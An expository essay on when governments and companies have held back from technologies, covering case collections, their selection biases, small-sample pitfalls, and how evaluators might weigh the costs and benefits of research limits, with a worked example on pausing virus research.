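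*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Their reasons included cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments and real concern about risk. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than self-interest would predict, and more common than people expected at the time.

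Maas does not think this makes restraint easy for AI. Several of the abandoned technologies needed years of work before they could earn anything, and one institution controlled them. AI companies have products to sell during development. In a forum comment, Maas said his full list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much further analysis.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases they have investigated.

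| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and public opposition |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

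Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can overcome very large incentives, especially when regulators enforce them. His biggest doubt is whether vaccine manufacturers were really tempted. Faster vaccines might have been worth trillions to the world, but it is unclear how much of that they could have collected. If they stood to gain little, their caution is weak evidence of how a company would behave with a fortune at stake.

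### Missing cases and small numbers

All these collections depend on which cases somebody noticed, and *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) shows how much that can matter. In a sample of 91 abandoned AI systems from a public incident database, ethical concerns had contributed in 81. The researchers also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems, who described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that they thought should have been abandoned. Ethical concerns came up in 3 of those 17. A shortage of money, skills or time came up in 9, compared with 4 of the 91 public cases.

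The survey is tiny and its respondents volunteered, but the gap between 89% and 18% is too wide to ignore. Journalists write about systems that discriminate against people, but rarely about projects that ran out of money.

Missing cases can make restraint look rarer than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 limits succeed, and that historians record half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, since a success leaves no event to record. The record would then contain 30 failures and 4 successes, which gives a success rate of about 12% instead of the true 40%.

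Collections can also err the other way, by counting a technology as resisted when it was just a bad product. Maas includes electric cars, which lost their share of the American market in the early twentieth century, and attributes the loss to drivers seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Weak batteries would also explain much of it. Before crediting restraint, anyone judging a case should look for someone who was ready to pay for the technology, such as a customer, an investor or a rival who went ahead.

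The small number of cases is a separate problem. If a theory has five conditions for success, such as few capable actors or weak demand, and each is either present or absent, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations. Four cases would leave at least 28 of these untested, and even 21 cases would leave at least eleven. To isolate the effect of one condition, an investigator needs two cases that differ only in that condition, and such pairs are rare.

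Four cases also make it easy to find a pattern by luck. If two attempts succeeded and two failed, and the five conditions have no effect and occur at random, like coin tosses, the chance that a given condition is present in both successes and absent from both failures is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the five fits this pattern is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28%.

### Counting costs on both sides

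When restraint stops useful research that later resumes, the loss is the delay rather than the full value of the discovery, but delays can compound. Korzekwa points out that nuclear plants were getting cheaper as builders gained experience, until regulation and opposition from around 1970 reduced construction and slowed that learning. He also notes that opponents of geoengineering experiments cite a lack of safety evidence, which is missing partly because of such opposition.

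**Chilling of permitted work.** Scientists may avoid research that is allowed if they can't tell what a limit covers. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says scientists could read a vague ban on mirror bacteria as allowing everything short of the last trivial step, or as forbidding any biochemistry that might someday help create them. An article in Just Security warns that people tend to remember moratoria as stricter than they were. The 2010 biodiversity decision, for example, only invited governments to consider guidance. An evaluator can estimate chilling by comparing grant applications in neighbouring, permitted fields before and after the limit, and by asking researchers what work they dropped.

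A familiar complaint, which Just Security also makes, is that limits bind mostly careful people. An evaluator can measure this effect by comparing open and secretive projects before and after a limit. Suppose 10 of 20 projects publish their plans, and a limit stops eight of those and two of the secretive ones. The total falls by half, but the open share falls from 50% to 20%. The evaluator should report both figures, because outsiders now know less about the remaining projects, even though the number of secretive ones has fallen from 10 to eight.

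**Public trust.** Scientists can gain public trust by showing restraint and lose it by refusing to. Hurlbut describes how people still hold up Asilomar as a model of scientists winning the public's confidence by taking responsibility. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that the virologists who defended their research most vehemently ended up with no say in the 2025 rules. Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *When Governance Lags* finds that rules for other technologies often came only after mistakes had strained trust. Surveys of public trust before and after a decision would be better evidence than these accounts.

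An assessment should also count the harm that could come from not restraining research, including accidents, deliberate misuse and the harsher rules that may follow a disaster. Possible cures that a limit might delay and possible pandemics that it might prevent both count, each weighted by its probability. The assessment should include only the harm that the limit would prevent, after allowing for displacement of the research.

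Institutions seldom weigh harms and benefits so evenly. Korzekwa observes that regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone holds them responsible for refusing something good. A company that profits from success while others bear most of the damage from failure has the opposite bias.

### Two fair judges, two verdicts

Suppose a government pauses a type of virus research for three years. Two evaluators agree that an escaped virus would kill 10 million people and that half of the work moved abroad to equally safe laboratories. They also agree that the pause had a 10% chance of delaying by one year a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives a year. They disagree only about the yearly chance that the research causes a pandemic, and both figures fall within the range Gryphon Scientific gave for American laboratories.

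| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pandemic in each year of research | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| Expected deaths from three years of research | 3,000 | 600 |
| Expected deaths prevented, after displacement | 1,500 | 300 |
| Expected deaths from the delayed vaccine | 500 | 500 |
| Was the pause worthwhile? | Yes | No |

If the foreign laboratories were twice as dangerous, the pause would prevent no deaths and both judges would reject it. Evidence about displacement could therefore settle this dispute even if nobody agreed on the accident rate.

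Even perfect data would not settle some other disagreements, such as the one over SPICE, the cancelled British hose test. Low and his co-authors report that specialists in responsible innovation remember the cancellation as a healthy result of the review they had designed. Many scientists in the field consider the same review too burdensome. The specialists are judging whether researchers considered where their work might lead, while the scientists are judging whether anyone learned how the hose behaves.

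Judges can also differ over how long to wait before judging. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers usually treat the plan as a warning, partly because a proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to that country's rivals. But some researchers also value it for widening the range of agreements that governments can imagine, a benefit that a judge in 1950 could not have recorded.
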